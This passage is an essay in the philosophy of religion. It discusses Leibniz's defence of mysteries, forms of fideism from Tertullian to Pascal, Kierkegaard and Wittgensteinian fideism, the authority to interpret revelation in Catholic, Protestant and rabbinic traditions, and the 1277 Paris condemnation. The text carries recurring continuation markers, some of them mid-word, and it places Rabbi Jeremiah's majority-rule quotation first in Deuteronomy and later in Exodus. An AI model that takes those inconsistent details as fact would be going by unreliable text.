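The two men may have been closer than this suggests. Leibniz noticed that in a late reply to a critic, Bayle denied that anyone had proofs against the faith and allowed that somebody might one day answer his objections. The objections would then be unanswered but not unanswerable. A Christian can consistently believe a doctrine that faces an unanswered objection, as a physicist can keep a good theory despite one unexplained anomaly, but she cannot consistently believe a doctrine that she thinks reason has disproved.

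### Who has to prove what

Leibniz, who had trained as a lawyer, based the next part of his defence on the presumption of innocence. A defendant has to answer the charges, but until somebody proves them, the court presumes he is innocent, so he does not have to prove it himself. Similarly, Leibniz says, someone who accepts a mystery on the authority of revelation need not show that it is possible. The opponent must prove that it is impossible, and the believer need only find the fault in that proof.

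This is fair for one particular charge, that a doctrine contradicts itself. Anyone who makes that charge is making a definite claim and ought to produce the contradiction. Like Aquinas's peasant, he cannot call the doctrine false merely because it is beyond him. It is also unreasonable to ask a believer to prove her doctrine consistent before she holds it, since few people could do that for their views on anything.

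But the burden shifts to the believer once an objector sets out the four statements and derives a contradiction from the ordinary rules of identity, as Leibniz asked objectors to do. The believer must then say which statement has a double meaning or which rule fails. Leibniz accepted this, and gave his own answer about the word "God". Replying only that the doctrine is above reason would not be enough.

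The presumption also establishes less than Leibniz wanted. He says people should presume anything to be possible until someone proves it impossible. In 1800 nobody had proved or refuted Fermat's last theorem, so a mathematician who followed this advice would have presumed both the theorem and its denial possible. But mathematical truths are necessary, so one of the two was impossible. Antognazza raises the same difficulty about religion. The presumption applies equally to belief in a God who is three persons, belief in a God with no inner distinctions, and every other belief that nobody has refuted. She concludes that Leibniz needs the motives of credibility to favour one revelation over the rest.

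He agrees that these motives come first. A new governor, he says, must show the assembly his letters of appointment before he presides over it, and afterwards it defers to him. But he also admits that the evidence for Christianity gives only "moral certainty", which means a very high probability. He therefore cannot dismiss every merely probable objection, as he sometimes does, on the grounds that everyone knows the mysteries to be unlikely. If the case for a revelation rests on probabilities, the believer has to weigh the probabilities against it too.

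Leibniz's own best example involves weighing evidence. He imagines a man who spends a fortune every day on feeding the poor and whom several witnesses accuse of a petty theft. Everybody would laugh at the charge, and rightly, because what they know of the man outweighs the testimony. Leibniz thinks people should treat Bayle's complaints about God the same way. But the theft would be a small exception to a long record that people have seen for themselves, whereas the suffering Bayle cites is a large part of the record from which anyone would judge whether God is good. Leibniz can set it aside only if he has proved God's goodness in some other way. He believed he had, by arguments that do not depend on revelation, but a reader who finds them unconvincing has no established goodness to weigh against the suffering.

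## Fideism: faith without support from reason

A parish priest asks three members of his congregation what reason they have to believe that Christ rose from the dead. One woman says she has none and needs none, because arguments cannot settle the matter either way. A man says every argument he knows counts against it, but he believes it anyway. Another woman thinks the priest has asked the wrong sort of question. She doesn't hold this belief the way she holds beliefs about bus timetables, so the same tests don't suit it.

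Philosophers have called all three views fideism. The first makes faith independent of reason, the second opposes faith to reason, and the third, the teacher's, holds that religion has its own standards. Leibniz thought a Christian must be able to answer objections, and Aquinas thought outward signs should support her trust. Each of the three parishioners has an excuse for not answering objections and for trusting without such signs.

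### A name that few people choose

The word "fideism" is much more recent than most of the people it describes. Carroll (2008), in *The traditions of fideism*, found *fidéisme* in a French Catholic periodical of 1854, where a priest applied it to Félicité de Lamennais, who had argued that individual reason cannot reach the truths of religion. In 1879 Eugène Ménégoz, a Protestant theologian in Paris, used it for his own view that faith saves people whatever doctrines they accept, apparently thinking he had coined it. Catholic followers of Aquinas soon used it to criticize anyone who relied on faith alone to establish that God exists. Ménégoz learned of the Catholic use only in about 1907, when Pope Pius X condemned fideism in an encyclical.

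Ménégoz accepted the label "fideist", but hardly anyone has since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with a change in the meaning of "faith", which once meant something like trust. As philosophers came to treat God as a hypothesis that needed evidence, "faith" came to mean believing without enough evidence. A fideist then seems to claim that it is rational to behave irrationally, and few people want to defend that. People whom critics call fideists have more often objected to one narrow account of reason than to reason itself.

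A loose definition causes a different problem. Carroll points out that if a fideist is anyone who thinks natural reason alone cannot establish the truth about religion, nearly all religious thinkers are fideists. Aquinas would be one about the Trinity. The word is useful only if it marks a disagreement with him, and the clearest disagreement is about reasons for believing that God revealed a mystery. Aquinas thinks people can have good ones, even though they cannot prove the mystery itself. A thorough fideist thinks people need no such reasons, or should not look for them.

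### Tertullian's silly story

Tertullian is known as the most extreme fideist because of a phrase he never wrote, *credo quia absurdum*, "I believe because it is absurd". His actual words come from *On the Flesh of Christ*, where he argued against the followers of Marcion, a second-century Christian teacher who held that Christ had only seemed to have a human body. Marcion thought that birth, with its blood and bandages, was beneath God's dignity.

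Tertullian replies that crucifixion is more shameful than birth, yet Marcion had left the crucifixion in his scriptures. If Marcion can accept a God who dies on a cross, he has no reason to be squeamish about one who lies in a manger. Tertullian quotes Paul's remark that God chose the foolish things of the world to shame the wise. He writes that the death of God's Son is credible "because it is silly", and that his resurrection is certain "because it is impossible". He then asks how any of this could have happened to someone with no flesh to crucify.

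So the famous lines are part of an argument. Tertullian takes something his opponent Marcion accepts and shows that Marcion's objection would rule that out too. He also gives positive reasons, for example that Christ came to die and only what has been born can die. He even demands Marcion's credentials, telling him to foretell something if he is a prophet.

"Certain because impossible" would fail as a general rule, since it would make every tall story certain. Scholars have looked for a more defensible reading. James Moffatt compared it with a point in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, that people would hardly have come to believe something so unlikely unless it were true. For example, a fisherman who says he lost a huge fish because he dropped the net is more believable than one who says the fish was too strong for him. But Søes (2024), in *Credible because it is silly*, reports that Moffatt himself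 did not think Tertullian meant this. Søes reads the lines as a real paradox: given who God is, the Son's death should have been impossible, yet it happened. Whatever Tertullian meant by "silly", scholars now generally agree that he was not rejecting reason.

### Montaigne and the kitchen scales

The French essayist Michel de Montaigne (1533–1592) is a better example. His longest essay defends Raymond Sebond, a Spanish theologian who had tried to prove the Christian faith from nature. Butcher (2013), in *Fideism, Evidentialism, and the Epistemology of Religious Belief*, quotes a remark from the essay that Christians are wrong to support their belief with human reasons. In the essay, however, this is an objection others had made to Sebond, and Montaigne only partly agrees with it. He says that people grasp the mysteries by faith alone, but that it is still a fine thing to use reason to serve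 faith.

Montaigne's more radical argument answers readers who thought Sebond's proofs were weak by saying that everybody's proofs are weak. The ancient sceptics had argued this at length, and a Latin translation of one of them, Sextus Empiricus, had appeared in 1562. Montaigne says that people need an instrument to judge whether things are as they appear, a proof to check the instrument, and an instrument to check the proof. A cook who doubts her kitchen scales can test them with a brass weight, but if she doubts the weight too, she would have to test it on the scales she already doubts.

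If reason cannot be used to establish even its own reliability, then lacking its support does not count against faith. Catholics used this against Protestants, who were asking people to leave the Church because of arguments about scripture. Montaigne concluded that since he was unfit to choose, he would stay where God had put him. The philosopher Terence Penelhum calls this conformist fideism, because it treats faith as loyalty to a tradition, and contrasts it with the passionate fideism he finds in Pascal and Kierkegaard.

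The argument does stop a Protestant from claiming that reason is on his side, but it doesn't support Catholicism either, and it would equally keep a Lutheran in Saxony a Lutheran. Montaigne noticed how much depends on birthplace, remarking in the same essay that people are Christians in the same way that they are Périgordians or Germans. He also aptly compared the argument to a fencer's last desperate stroke, in which he gives up his own weapon to make his opponent lose his. Two centuries later Hume also wrote that Christianity rests on faith and not on reason, and added that anyone who believes it must be conscious of a continued miracle in his own person. He meant this as mockery, but his premise was much the same as the sceptical Catholics'.

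### Pascal's heart and Pascal's bet

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a mathematician, agreed that reason has limits, but he did not think it worthless. In the *Pensées*, his unfinished notes for a defence of Christianity, he gives an example from arithmetic. Reason can prove that no square number is exactly double another, although there are near misses, such as 49, which is one less than twice 25. But reason can't prove everything the proof depends on. Pascal says that people know by the heart that space has three dimensions and that numbers are infinite.

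The heart, in this sense, is the power to grasp starting points without argument. Pascal held that people also come to God through the heart, and that the usual proofs lead at best to a "god of the philosophers" whom nobody would worship. This view is attractive for mathematics but less convincing for God, because everyone who learns to count finds that numbers have no end, while people do not all find the same God, or any God. Pascal perhaps saw this difficulty, since he also collected prophecies and miracles as evidence, which a thorough fideist would not do.

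Pascal's wager is for a reader who does not sense God in the heart and who thinks the evidence cannot settle whether God exists. Such a reader still has to live either religiously or not, so Pascal asks which is the better bet. Let *p* be the chance that God exists, *b* the value of the happiness God would give a believer, and *c* the value of what the reader gives up by living religiously. The bet is worth taking if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. If *p* is one in a thousand, *b* must be more than a thousand times *c*. Pascal says eternal happiness is infinitely valuable, so the bet is worth taking however small *p* is, as long as it isn't zero.

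Pascal's wager is a practical argument that gives people a motive to believe in God but no evidence that he exists, much like an offer of ten thousand pounds to believe that the moon is hollow. Pascal knew that people can't believe at will, so he advised the reader to go to Mass and take holy water, expecting belief to follow. William James thought that if he were God, he would enjoy denying such believers their reward. This is a little unfair, because Pascal meant the wager to lead people toward faith, not to replace it.

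The infinite prize causes a worse problem. Suppose a reader gives Catholicism one chance in a hundred of being true and some rival religion one in ten thousand, and each promises endless happiness to its own followers. A hundredth of infinity and a ten-thousandth of infinity are both infinite, so the calculation doesn't favour either religion. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that tossing a coin to decide whether to become religious would also have infinite expected value. The same is true of any action that has some chance of leading to conversion, such as going out for a beer.

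The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to repair Pascal's wager. Jeff Jordan accepts that the wager cannot choose between religions and claims only that it rules out atheism and agnosticism. Joshua Golding treats the prize as very large but finite, so that the best bet is the religion most likely to lead to it. But people need evidence to judge which religion that is, and the wager was meant for people who thought the evidence could not guide them.

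### Out over deep water

Kierkegaard thought that better evidence would undermine faith. He published his *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846) under the name of an invented author, Johannes Climacus, so it may not always give his own opinion. Climacus says that if he could grasp God objectively, he would not have faith, and that to keep his faith he must hold on to the uncertainty, as if he were out over seventy thousand fathoms of water.

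Climacus has two main reasons. First, historians only ever approximate the truth, since someone may find another manuscript next year, so a person who rests her whole life on their results has to keep waiting for new ones. Second, somebody could follow a proof that God exists, agree with the conclusion and carry on as before, as he might on hearing of a newly discovered moon of Saturn. Climacus thinks that a God in whom people could believe so indifferently would not be God.

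The second point is a good one, and Aquinas made a similar one about the demons, but it shows only that evidence is not enough for faith. A surgeon who thinks an operation has an 80 per cent chance of success may still commit herself to it completely, because half an operation is the worst choice available. If a new scan raises her estimate to 95 per cent, she does not become less committed. Similarly, a husband with good evidence that his wife loves him can still love her passionately, though Kierkegaard is right that he would spoil something by hiring a detective to check every week.

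Climacus also considers Christian belief a paradox, because it holds that the eternal God became a particular man at a particular time. A believer holds this "against the understanding", but Climacus adds that nobody can believe mere nonsense in this way, because the understanding will recognize it as nonsense and prevent him. The believer therefore still needs reason to tell a paradox from nonsense, and has to consider objections such as Toland's that a particular mystery is nonsense.

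### The genius and the apostle

In 1842 the Danish pastor Adolph Peter Adler announced that Christ had dictated a new doctrine to him. After the Church authorities questioned him, he began to describe the revelation as a first, imperfect attempt at ideas he would later express better. Kierkegaard wrote a book about the case but published only one piece of it, in 1849. It appears in English as "Of the Difference between a Genius and an Apostle" in Kierkegaard's *The Present Age* (1962).

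Kierkegaard complains that clergymen praise St Paul for his brilliance and his beautiful similes. He says that Paul ranks rather low as a writer of similes and as a stylist, and that as a genius he compares poorly with Plato or Shakespeare. For Kierkegaard, Paul matters because he is an apostle, a man whom God called and sent, and an apostle differs from a genius in three ways.

A genius may be a century ahead of his time and seem paradoxical at first, but people eventually absorb what he has found. In the 1660s Isaac Newton was perhaps the only person alive who could do the calculus that seventeen-year-olds now do for homework. An apostle's message, by contrast, stays as new and strange after eighteen centuries as it was on the first day, because people could never have arrived at it by developing their own ideas.

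A genius also has only his own gifts, so people judge him by the quality of what he says, whereas an apostle has authority from God. Kierkegaard explains authority with everyday examples. Two men can say "Go!" equally well, but what matters is that only one of them has the right to give the order. A subject insults the king by asking whether he is clever before deciding to obey him. A son who obeys his father because his father is a genius isn't really obeying him. Likewise, when Christ and a theology student called Petersen both say that there is an eternal life, neither statement is deeper than the other. Plato's discussion of immortality is much deeper than both, "but then poor Plato has no authority whatsoever".

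Finally, a genius and an apostle differ in purpose. A genius works because it is his nature to and need not care whether anyone benefits, while an apostle exists for the sake of other people. Like a man carrying a letter into town, the apostle is responsible for delivering the message but not for what it says.

Kierkegaard argues that authority must be separate from depth. If a teacher's authority came from the depth of his teaching, a pupil who understood it completely would be the teacher's equal, and the authority would vanish. This happens with Euclid, whose word nobody needs after following the proof. So a preacher who recommends Christianity for its depth is inviting people to accept it for reasons unrelated to obedience. Kierkegaard says they would be treating the apostle as a candidate in an examination.

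The essay explains the difference between admiring a message and believing a messenger very well, but its examples are mostly of people who give orders. When a policeman tells a driver to stop, the driver has a new duty. "There is an eternal life" is a statement, and no order can make a statement true. If the policeman tells the driver that it rained in Leeds yesterday, he deserves belief only if he is in a position to know. Christ's word could settle the question of eternal life because he knew the answer. An apostle's word could settle it because he carries a message from someone who knows, so his hearers need some reason to think that the message came from that person.

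Kierkegaard denies that an apostle's hearers can have proof that God sent him. A king can send soldiers or a ring with his messenger to show who sent him, but God is spirit and gives no such proof. Even a miracle gives no certainty, because people have to believe in the miracle too. The apostle can offer only his own statement that God called him and his willingness to suffer for it. If he used influence or force to win people over, he would lose his cause. He tells his hearers that they are eternally responsible for how they respond, and leaves the choice to them.

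### What Bautain had to sign

While Kierkegaard was writing, the Catholic Church was dealing with fideists of its own. Many French priests blamed the Revolution on the eighteenth century's confidence in individual reason. Lamennais and others, whom historians call traditionalists, taught that people learn religious truth from what God first revealed and society has handed down, and that nobody can reach it alone. Louis Bautain, a priest who taught philosophy in Strasbourg, similarly denied that reason could prove God's existence. His bishop objected, and in 1840 Bautain signed six propositions:

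1. Reason can prove with certainty that God exists and that his perfections are infinite. Faith comes after revelation, so a believer cannot decently appeal to it when arguing with an atheist.
2. The traditions of the synagogue and of Christianity prove with certainty that God gave the revelation to Moses.
3. The proof from Christ's miracles, which was striking for those who saw them, has not lost its force for later generations.
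4. Nobody has the right to expect an unbeliever to accept the resurrection before giving him definite proofs of it.
5. On these questions reason comes before faith and should lead people to it.
6. Although original sin has weakened reason, it remains strong enough to lead people with certainty to God's existence and to the revelations made through Moses and Christ.

The proposition about miracles directly contradicts Lessing's complaint that he had only reports of them. The proposition about the resurrection is fair to unbelievers and does the opposite of what Kierkegaard's apostle does. Lamennais eventually broke with Rome, whereas Bautain, as Carroll notes, submitted. Bautain's position was odd, because he had doubted that reason could do much without authority and now accepted, at least partly on authority, that it could.

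In *Dei Filius*, the First Vatican Council made the main points binding on all Catholics. It condemned anyone who denies that natural reason can know God with certainty. It also condemned the view that outward signs cannot make a revelation credible, and that therefore only inner experience or private inspiration should move people to faith. This would exclude Kierkegaard's account of the apostle, and perhaps the first woman in the congregation.

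The Council condemned the opposite views just as severely, namely that God could not or need not teach people by revelation, and that human beings can and should reach all truth by their own continual progress. Its main worry was unbelief. Amesbury (2022), in *Notes to Fideism*, observes that the word "fideism" does not occur in the Council's documents, and Carroll describes the rejection of traditionalism as implicit.

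The bishops did not name any successful proof of God's existence, so a Catholic may think that every proof she has read is faulty. She must still believe that reason can establish God's existence. If she believes this only because the Council taught it, she is accepting on faith that reason can support her faith, though someone who has found a sound argument need not.

### Religion by its own standards

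The retired teacher's answer to the priest owes most to Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951). In lectures of 1938, Wittgenstein imagined someone saying that there is a German aeroplane overhead. If he replied that he wasn't so sure, he and the speaker would be fairly close. If the speaker said instead that he believed in a Last Judgement, and Wittgenstein gave the same reply, there would be an enormous gulf between them. The believer brings the thought of judgement to everything he does, rather than estimating the chance of a future event, and the other man does not live with that thought at all.

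Wittgenstein called the various ways people use words, such as giving orders, telling jokes and praying, "language-games", and compared them to tools with different uses. Some of his followers seemed to conclude that religion is one such game, which can be judged only by its own rules. Kai Nielsen named this "Wittgensteinian fideism" in a hostile article of 1967, aimed mainly at Norman Malcolm and Peter Winch. Nielsen replied that people once talked about witches and fairies too, with settled rules for what counted as a sign of one. Someone who followed those rules perfectly was still wrong, because there are no witches, so a whole practice can rest on a mistake that people outside it can sometimes see.

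Critics later applied the label most often to D. Z. Phillips, who protested that he had never said religion was immune from criticism or cut off from the rest of life. He denied only that religious beliefs relate to evidence the way hypotheses do. He has a point about much religious speech, since a man who thanks God for his daughter's birth is not trying to explain how it happened. But Christians who recite the creeds also affirm that Christ suffered under Pontius Pilate, a governor whose province and dates are known, and a mother who prays for a sick child generally hopes that the child will recover. Wittgenstein himself compared language to an old city whose streets run into each other, which makes it hard to see how religious language could be separate from the rest.

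Duncan Pritchard has a more careful version. He takes from Wittgenstein's last notes the idea that every inquiry depends on commitments that nobody tests. A historian of the French Revolution, for example, doesn't first check that the world existed in 1789. Pritchard argues that if all reasoning depends on commitments that people haven't reasoned their way to, the religious believer is no worse off than anyone else. This answers the charge that only believers have unproved starting points. But historians of every religion share the assumption about 1789 and couldn't work without it, whereas they can do their work with different beliefs about the Trinity.

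### Which apostle?

In 1844 a young merchant in Shiraz who called himself the Báb announced that God had sent him with a new revelation. He had no army and refused to recant, and a firing squad in Tabriz shot him in 1850. Kierkegaard was writing about apostles in those same years, and the Báb did everything he asks of one, as Paul had. Kierkegaard forbids the listener to ask for evidence or weigh the doctrine, so someone who heard both men would have no way to decide between them.

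Kierkegaard rejected Adler on the grounds that a man whom God has really called spends his life delivering the message and does not sit at home polishing his ideas as an author. That is a sensible test of conduct for identifying people who lose their nerve, but it can't identify a sincere man who is mistaken. Tertullian's demand that Marcion foretell something, or else agree with the apostles, would at least have given a listener something to check.

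The philosopher J. L. Mackie said that Kierkegaard was recommending "a sort of intellectual Russian roulette". Kierkegaard's defenders grant that the leap of faith looks arbitrary from outside, but reply that he was writing for people who already had faith, or thought they had, as many in 1840s Denmark did. On their reading, he was telling these people that they need not be embarrassed if they could not derive their faith from neutral premises. This answer does not help someone who has not made the leap, or who was raised to hold an opposing belief.

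John Bishop's reply is stronger because it claims much less. He defends what he calls a modest fideism, in which faith may go beyond the evidence but never against it. He builds on James, who held that people may let their feelings decide when a choice is live (they could really believe either side), forced and momentous, and the evidence cannot settle it. Bishop adds that the motive for the commitment and the content of the faith must be morally acceptable. Bishop's conditions rule out a revelation that commands cruelty or one that science or history has refuted. On his view, the believer takes the doctrine as true when she decides how to live, while admitting that her evidence does not establish it.

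On this account, two people could be entitled to incompatible faiths. Similarly, two doctors with the same unclear scan and a patient who can't wait may choose different treatments without either behaving badly, though at most one has chosen the right treatment. I think this humane view of religious disagreement is the best that a fideist can offer, but the comparison depends on there being no time for another test. Butcher denies that the evidence about God is as evenly balanced as Bishop supposes, and if he is right, people should go on examining it. C. Stephen Evans argues that sin has damaged human reason and that faith can guide people where reason fails. Butcher also questions why the same damage would have left people able to recognise a true faith.

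Bishop's fideism also relies heavily on reason. A believer must use it to establish that the evidence is balanced, check the doctrine against science and history, and examine its morals. Even if the doctrine passes these tests, she acts on it without the certainty that Aquinas thought belonged to faith. If she finds both Islam and Christianity believable and morally decent, she would learn from Bishop only that she may follow either.

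## Who interprets a revelation, and what this does to inquiry

A man dies and leaves his daughter "the house and everything in it". There is a vintage car in the garage, and her brothers say a garage is not part of a house. They all accept that he wrote the will, but he can no longer tell them what he meant. He might have named a solicitor whose decision they must accept. If he didn't, each can act on their own reading, or they can take a vote.

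Believers who accept the same revelation can still disagree about what it means, as Arius and the bishops who condemned him did over the same scriptures. Nobody can test a reading of a mystery the way a cook can test a reading of a recipe, by making the dish and tasting it, so whoever interprets the mystery has unusual power. The Catholic Church claims the authority to interpret revelation, Protestants have relied on individual readers, and the rabbis of the Talmud voted.

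### What Catholics owe to different teachings

The Catholic Church teaches that public revelation, the kind God addresses to everybody, ended with the apostles. Catholics may believe that Mary appeared at Lourdes in 1858, but they don't have to. Popes and bishops may explain what the apostles handed on, but they may not add to it.

The Church also asks for three grades of assent, depending on the teaching, which Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, described in a 1998 commentary. Catholics owe the assent of faith to whatever the Church teaches as revealed by God, such as the Trinity. They must firmly hold what it teaches as final without calling it revealed, such as the teaching that only men can be priests. When a pope teaches something without making it final, they owe him "religious submission of will and intellect", meaning they should sincerely try to accept it. In an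 earlier instruction, Ratzinger's office admitted that some teachings of this last kind had contained deficiencies. The instruction allows a theologian who cannot agree to explain his difficulties to the authorities, but not to campaign against them in the press.

The grades also limit how much one proven mistake would damage a faith that rests, as Aquinas's does, on an infallible source. The Church claims infallibility only for its final teachings, so a mistake in an ordinary one would not discredit the rest. But somebody has to say which teachings are final, and Catholic theologians still disagree about whether the condemnation of contraception is one of them.

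### Newman on growth and on the laity

John Henry Newman (1801–1890), an Anglican priest who became a Catholic and eventually a cardinal, asked how a Church that cannot add to revelation had come to teach so much that the apostles are not known to have said. The Council of Nicaea, for example, declared that the Son is of one substance with the Father, using a word that the Bible never applies to him. In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845), Newman answered that people discover what a large idea contains only by living with it and arguing about it. He offered seven "notes" for telling a healthy development from a corruption. A healthy development, for instance, follows logically from earlier teaching and protects it instead of overturning it. He expected people to disagree about particular cases, and thought God had probably provided an infallible authority to settle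 them.

An authoritative interpreter of revelation would be very useful, but that is no evidence that one exists. Newman's notes, his tests for telling genuine developments of doctrine from corruptions, are also hard to apply. Usury once meant charging for a loan, and in 1312 the Council of Vienne ruled that anyone who obstinately denied it was a sin should be punished as a heretic. Catholics now earn interest on savings accounts without believing they are sinning. Defenders say that the Church still condemns charging for the loan itself, and that interest compensates lenders for what their money could have earned elsewhere. They may be right, but a critic can use the same notes to argue that the Church reversed its teaching.

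In *On Consulting the Faithful in Matters of Doctrine* (1859), Newman argued that the beliefs of ordinary Catholics are evidence of what the apostles taught. He meant "consult" in the sense of consulting a barometer, to learn a fact and not to get advice. His main example was the fourth century, when many bishops signed vague or Arian creeds and, he said, the laity kept the faith of Nicaea. A Welsh bishop reported him to Rome for the essay.

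The example is less clear-cut than Newman made it. In 380 the emperor Theodosius needed soldiers to install a Nicene bishop in the main church of Constantinople, because so many people there opposed the bishop. Present-day laity also complicate Newman's case, since most of the American Catholics in Pew's survey called the bread and wine symbols. Newman could reply that he meant devout Catholics over many centuries, not everyone who identifies as Catholic in a survey. But somebody then has to decide who counts as devout, and if the bishops decide, they are choosing the witnesses who will check them.

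### Scripture in the hands of every reader

Martin Luther told the emperor at Worms in 1521 that he would not recant unless scripture or clear reason convinced him, because popes and councils had often contradicted one another. Protestants still held that some interpretations are better than others. The Westminster Confession of 1646 says that some parts of scripture are less plain than others, but that even unlearned people can understand what they need for salvation if they make proper use of ordinary means, such as sermons and study.

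In 1529 Luther met Ulrich Zwingli, the reformer of Zurich, at Marburg in the hope of uniting their movements. They agreed on fourteen of fifteen articles but disagreed about part of the last, which concerned the words "This is my body". Luther chalked the sentence on the table and insisted on its literal meaning. Zwingli thought that "is" meant "signifies", as it must when Christ says that he is the vine. Both men knew Greek and had risked a great deal to defend the Bible's authority, so it's hard to blame their disagreement on carelessness.

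Protestants have kept dividing, though one popular measure exaggerates how much. The *World Christian Encyclopedia* of 2001 counted more than 33,000 Christian denominations, but it counted a church once for every country it works in, so the Roman Catholic Church appears more than two hundred times. Protestants who agree that scripture is clear on essentials still disagree about baptism and about whether saved people can lose their salvation. One can always say that whatever sincere readers dispute is not essential, but that makes the claim that scripture is clear on essentials true by definition.

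Catholics say this record shows the need for an authority. But a convert to Catholicism has to judge for herself, from scripture and history, that the Church has the authority it claims. Newman accepted this. A man may use his own judgement to choose a lawyer and then take the lawyer's advice on points he could not have judged himself. The convert's certainty about everything the Church teaches still rests on that one choice, which she could have made badly.

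### The oven and the voice from heaven

A famous story about the rabbis' arrangement appears in Bava Metzia, part of the Babylonian Talmud. Early rabbis were disputing whether an oven built from separate pieces could become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer, the chief dissenter, said it could not, and the others said it could. Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* dates him to the first and second centuries.

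When his arguments failed, Eliezer said that if the law agreed with him, a carob tree would prove it, and the tree moved a hundred cubits. His colleagues replied that a tree proves nothing. He made a stream run backwards, and they rejected that too. Then he called on the walls of the schoolhouse, and they began to fall until Rabbi Joshua scolded them for interfering between scholars. In the translation in COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Bava Mezia 59a-b*, the walls stopped falling out of respect for Joshua but stayed crooked out of respect for Eliezer, and "are still standing thus inclined".

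Finally a voice from heaven declared that the law always agrees with Eliezer. Joshua stood up and quoted Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi, Jeremiah, explained that God had already given the Torah at Sinai and had written in it that people must follow the majority. Another rabbi afterwards met the prophet Elijah and asked what God had done when Joshua replied. Elijah answered that God had laughed and said, "My sons have defeated Me."

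Majority rule can be a good way of finding the truth. If seventy-one judges decide independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 96 per cent of the time. But this can't justify following the majority here, because heaven had just told the judges that the majority was wrong. Yeshivat Har Etzion (2024) accepts this and takes the story to mean that the majority's ruling prevails even over the truth as heaven sees it. On this reading the oven is impure because the court says so, much as a footballer is offside because the referee says so. That works well for a rule of purity, but it could hardly work for the number of persons in God, which no vote can change.

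Other readers have seen less conflict between the law and the truth. Nissim of Kairouan, an eleventh-century rabbi, suggested that the voice was testing whether the sages would abandon the rule they had received, as God tests Israel with a false prophet's sign in Deuteronomy 13. Sefaria's *The Oven of Akhnai and the Anxiety of Rabbinic Authority* summarises an argument by the historian Christine Hayes about the story's setting. Rabbis in the land of Israel lived under Roman law and could see officials overruling parts of the basic civil code, while those in Babylonia had no such model nearby. If so, Babylonian rabbis who were uneasy about overruling scripture may have been glad of a story in which God laughs.

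After the laugh, the rabbis burned everything that Eliezer had declared pure and banned him. His student Akiva broke the news, and Eliezer's grief made crops fail and brought about the death of the head of the court. Jeffrey Rubenstein, quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59*, concludes that God accepts majority rule, but not as an excuse for causing pain with words. The Talmud tells the story in a discussion of hurtful speech, which fits his reading. The majority was entitled to decide about the oven, but it was wrong to treat Eliezer as it did.

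Jeremiah's proof is weak, because the words he quotes from Exodus end a verse that begins by forbidding people to follow a majority into evil. So the rabbis base their authority to interpret scripture on a bold interpretation of it. The other traditions have a similar difficulty. Catholics base the Church's authority on texts that the Church interprets, and Protestants who rely on scripture alone have no list in scripture of the books that belong to it.

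The majority's ruling mainly governs what people do. Maimonides held that when sages disagree about a belief with no bearing on practice, nobody needs to rule on it. Eliezer could have treated the oven as impure while thinking the others mistaken. Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* tells of another dissenter, Akavia, who held to four rulings all his life but, as he was dying, told his son to give them up. He explained that he and his opponents had each received their traditions from a majority, while his son had heard Akavia's view from one man and the opposing view from many. Father and son could reasonably disagree about the same ruling because hearing it from different people gave them different evidence.

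### A morning at a disputation

In medieval universities, accepting a revelation still left scholars a great deal to argue about, and they argued in public by fixed rules. The master announced a question in advance, such as whether the world could have existed for ever. An advanced student proposed an answer and defended it against other students and visiting masters. At a later session the master gave his own answer, called a determination, and replied to the main objections. Twice a year, before Christmas and Easter, some masters held sessions at which anyone could raise any question. At one of these, for example, somebody asked Aquinas whether truth is stronger than wine, a king or a woman.

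The rules of disputation required participants to argue for heresies. A student who objected that God does not exist, because there is evil in the world, was doing his job, and a weak objection earned the master no credit. But the master could not rule in favour of the heresy, so the outcome was fixed before the debate began.

The practice still taught people to see the arguments for the other side. Aquinas said in one of these disputations that a master who settles a question only by citing authorities will leave his students sure of the answer but understanding nothing.

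### Paris, 1277

On 7 March 1277 Étienne Tempier, whose complaint about "two contrary truths" was quoted earlier, banned 219 propositions at Paris. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*, he excommunicated anyone who taught or listened to these propositions, unless they reported themselves within seven days. Sixteen masters of theology advised him, but Giles of Rome, a theologian of the time, complained that some of the bans owed more to the stubbornness of a few people than to the masters' advice.

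Tempier may have started before he received the pope's January letter asking him to look into rumours of heresy. Historians used to think that he acted hastily on that request, but he doesn't mention it in his introduction, and the pope wrote again in April, apparently unaware that anything had happened.

The examples in SUNY Geneseo's *The Condemnation of 1277 (Examples)* include the claims that no profession is superior to the philosopher's and that there was no first man. It isn't clear who held these views. Roland Hissette searched known writings by Siger of Brabant, Boethius of Dacia and three anonymous teachers. He could trace only 79 of the propositions to them with any probability, was unsure about 72, and found no source for 68. Many of those he traced were quotations from Aristotle or Arabic philosophers. Malcolm de Mowbray suggests that students had put forward many of the propositions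 in disputations, though Luca Bianchi disagrees. If de Mowbray is right, the bishop was punishing people partly for saying what the exercise required them to say.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian who died in 1916, thought that the ban had nevertheless helped science. Patapievici (2015), in *The ‘Pierre Duhem Thesis’*, says that Duhem was surprised to find that the Middle Ages had a physics. One condemned proposition was that God could not make several worlds. Aristotle had argued that there can be only one, because earth naturally falls to the centre of the world, and the earth of a second world would have to fall towards the centre of ours. Scholars now had to admit that God could make a second world, so they had to ask where its earth would fall. A century later, Nicole Oresme answered that it would fall towards the centre of its own world.

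That is a real gain, because Oresme had noticed that Aristotle's conclusion was not necessary. It doesn't show that the ban produced modern science, and no specialist now thinks it did, although the historian Edward Grant comes closest to Duhem's view. Oresme still believed that there is only one world. The theory of impetus, which Duhem saw as an ancestor of inertia, developed Aristotle's physics more than it rejected it. The ban also closed off some questions. Peter of Auvergne changed his published views on the eternity of the world and on infinite multitudes after 1277, which shows what he thought it safe to teach but may be weak evidence of what he had come to believe.

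Even the gain came more from a belief about God's power than from the penalty of excommunication. Anyone who thought that God can do anything that is not contradictory already had a reason to doubt Aristotle's proof, and a good opponent in a disputation could have pointed that out without any penalty.

### The Index and Italian scholars

The effects of a much longer campaign, the Catholic Church's censorship of books, can be estimated with data. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of forbidden books in 1559, and the Church published the last edition in 1948. For *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) collected data on 2,944 published scholars from Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications, including later editions, in today's library catalogues, and checked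 which scholars were on the Index.

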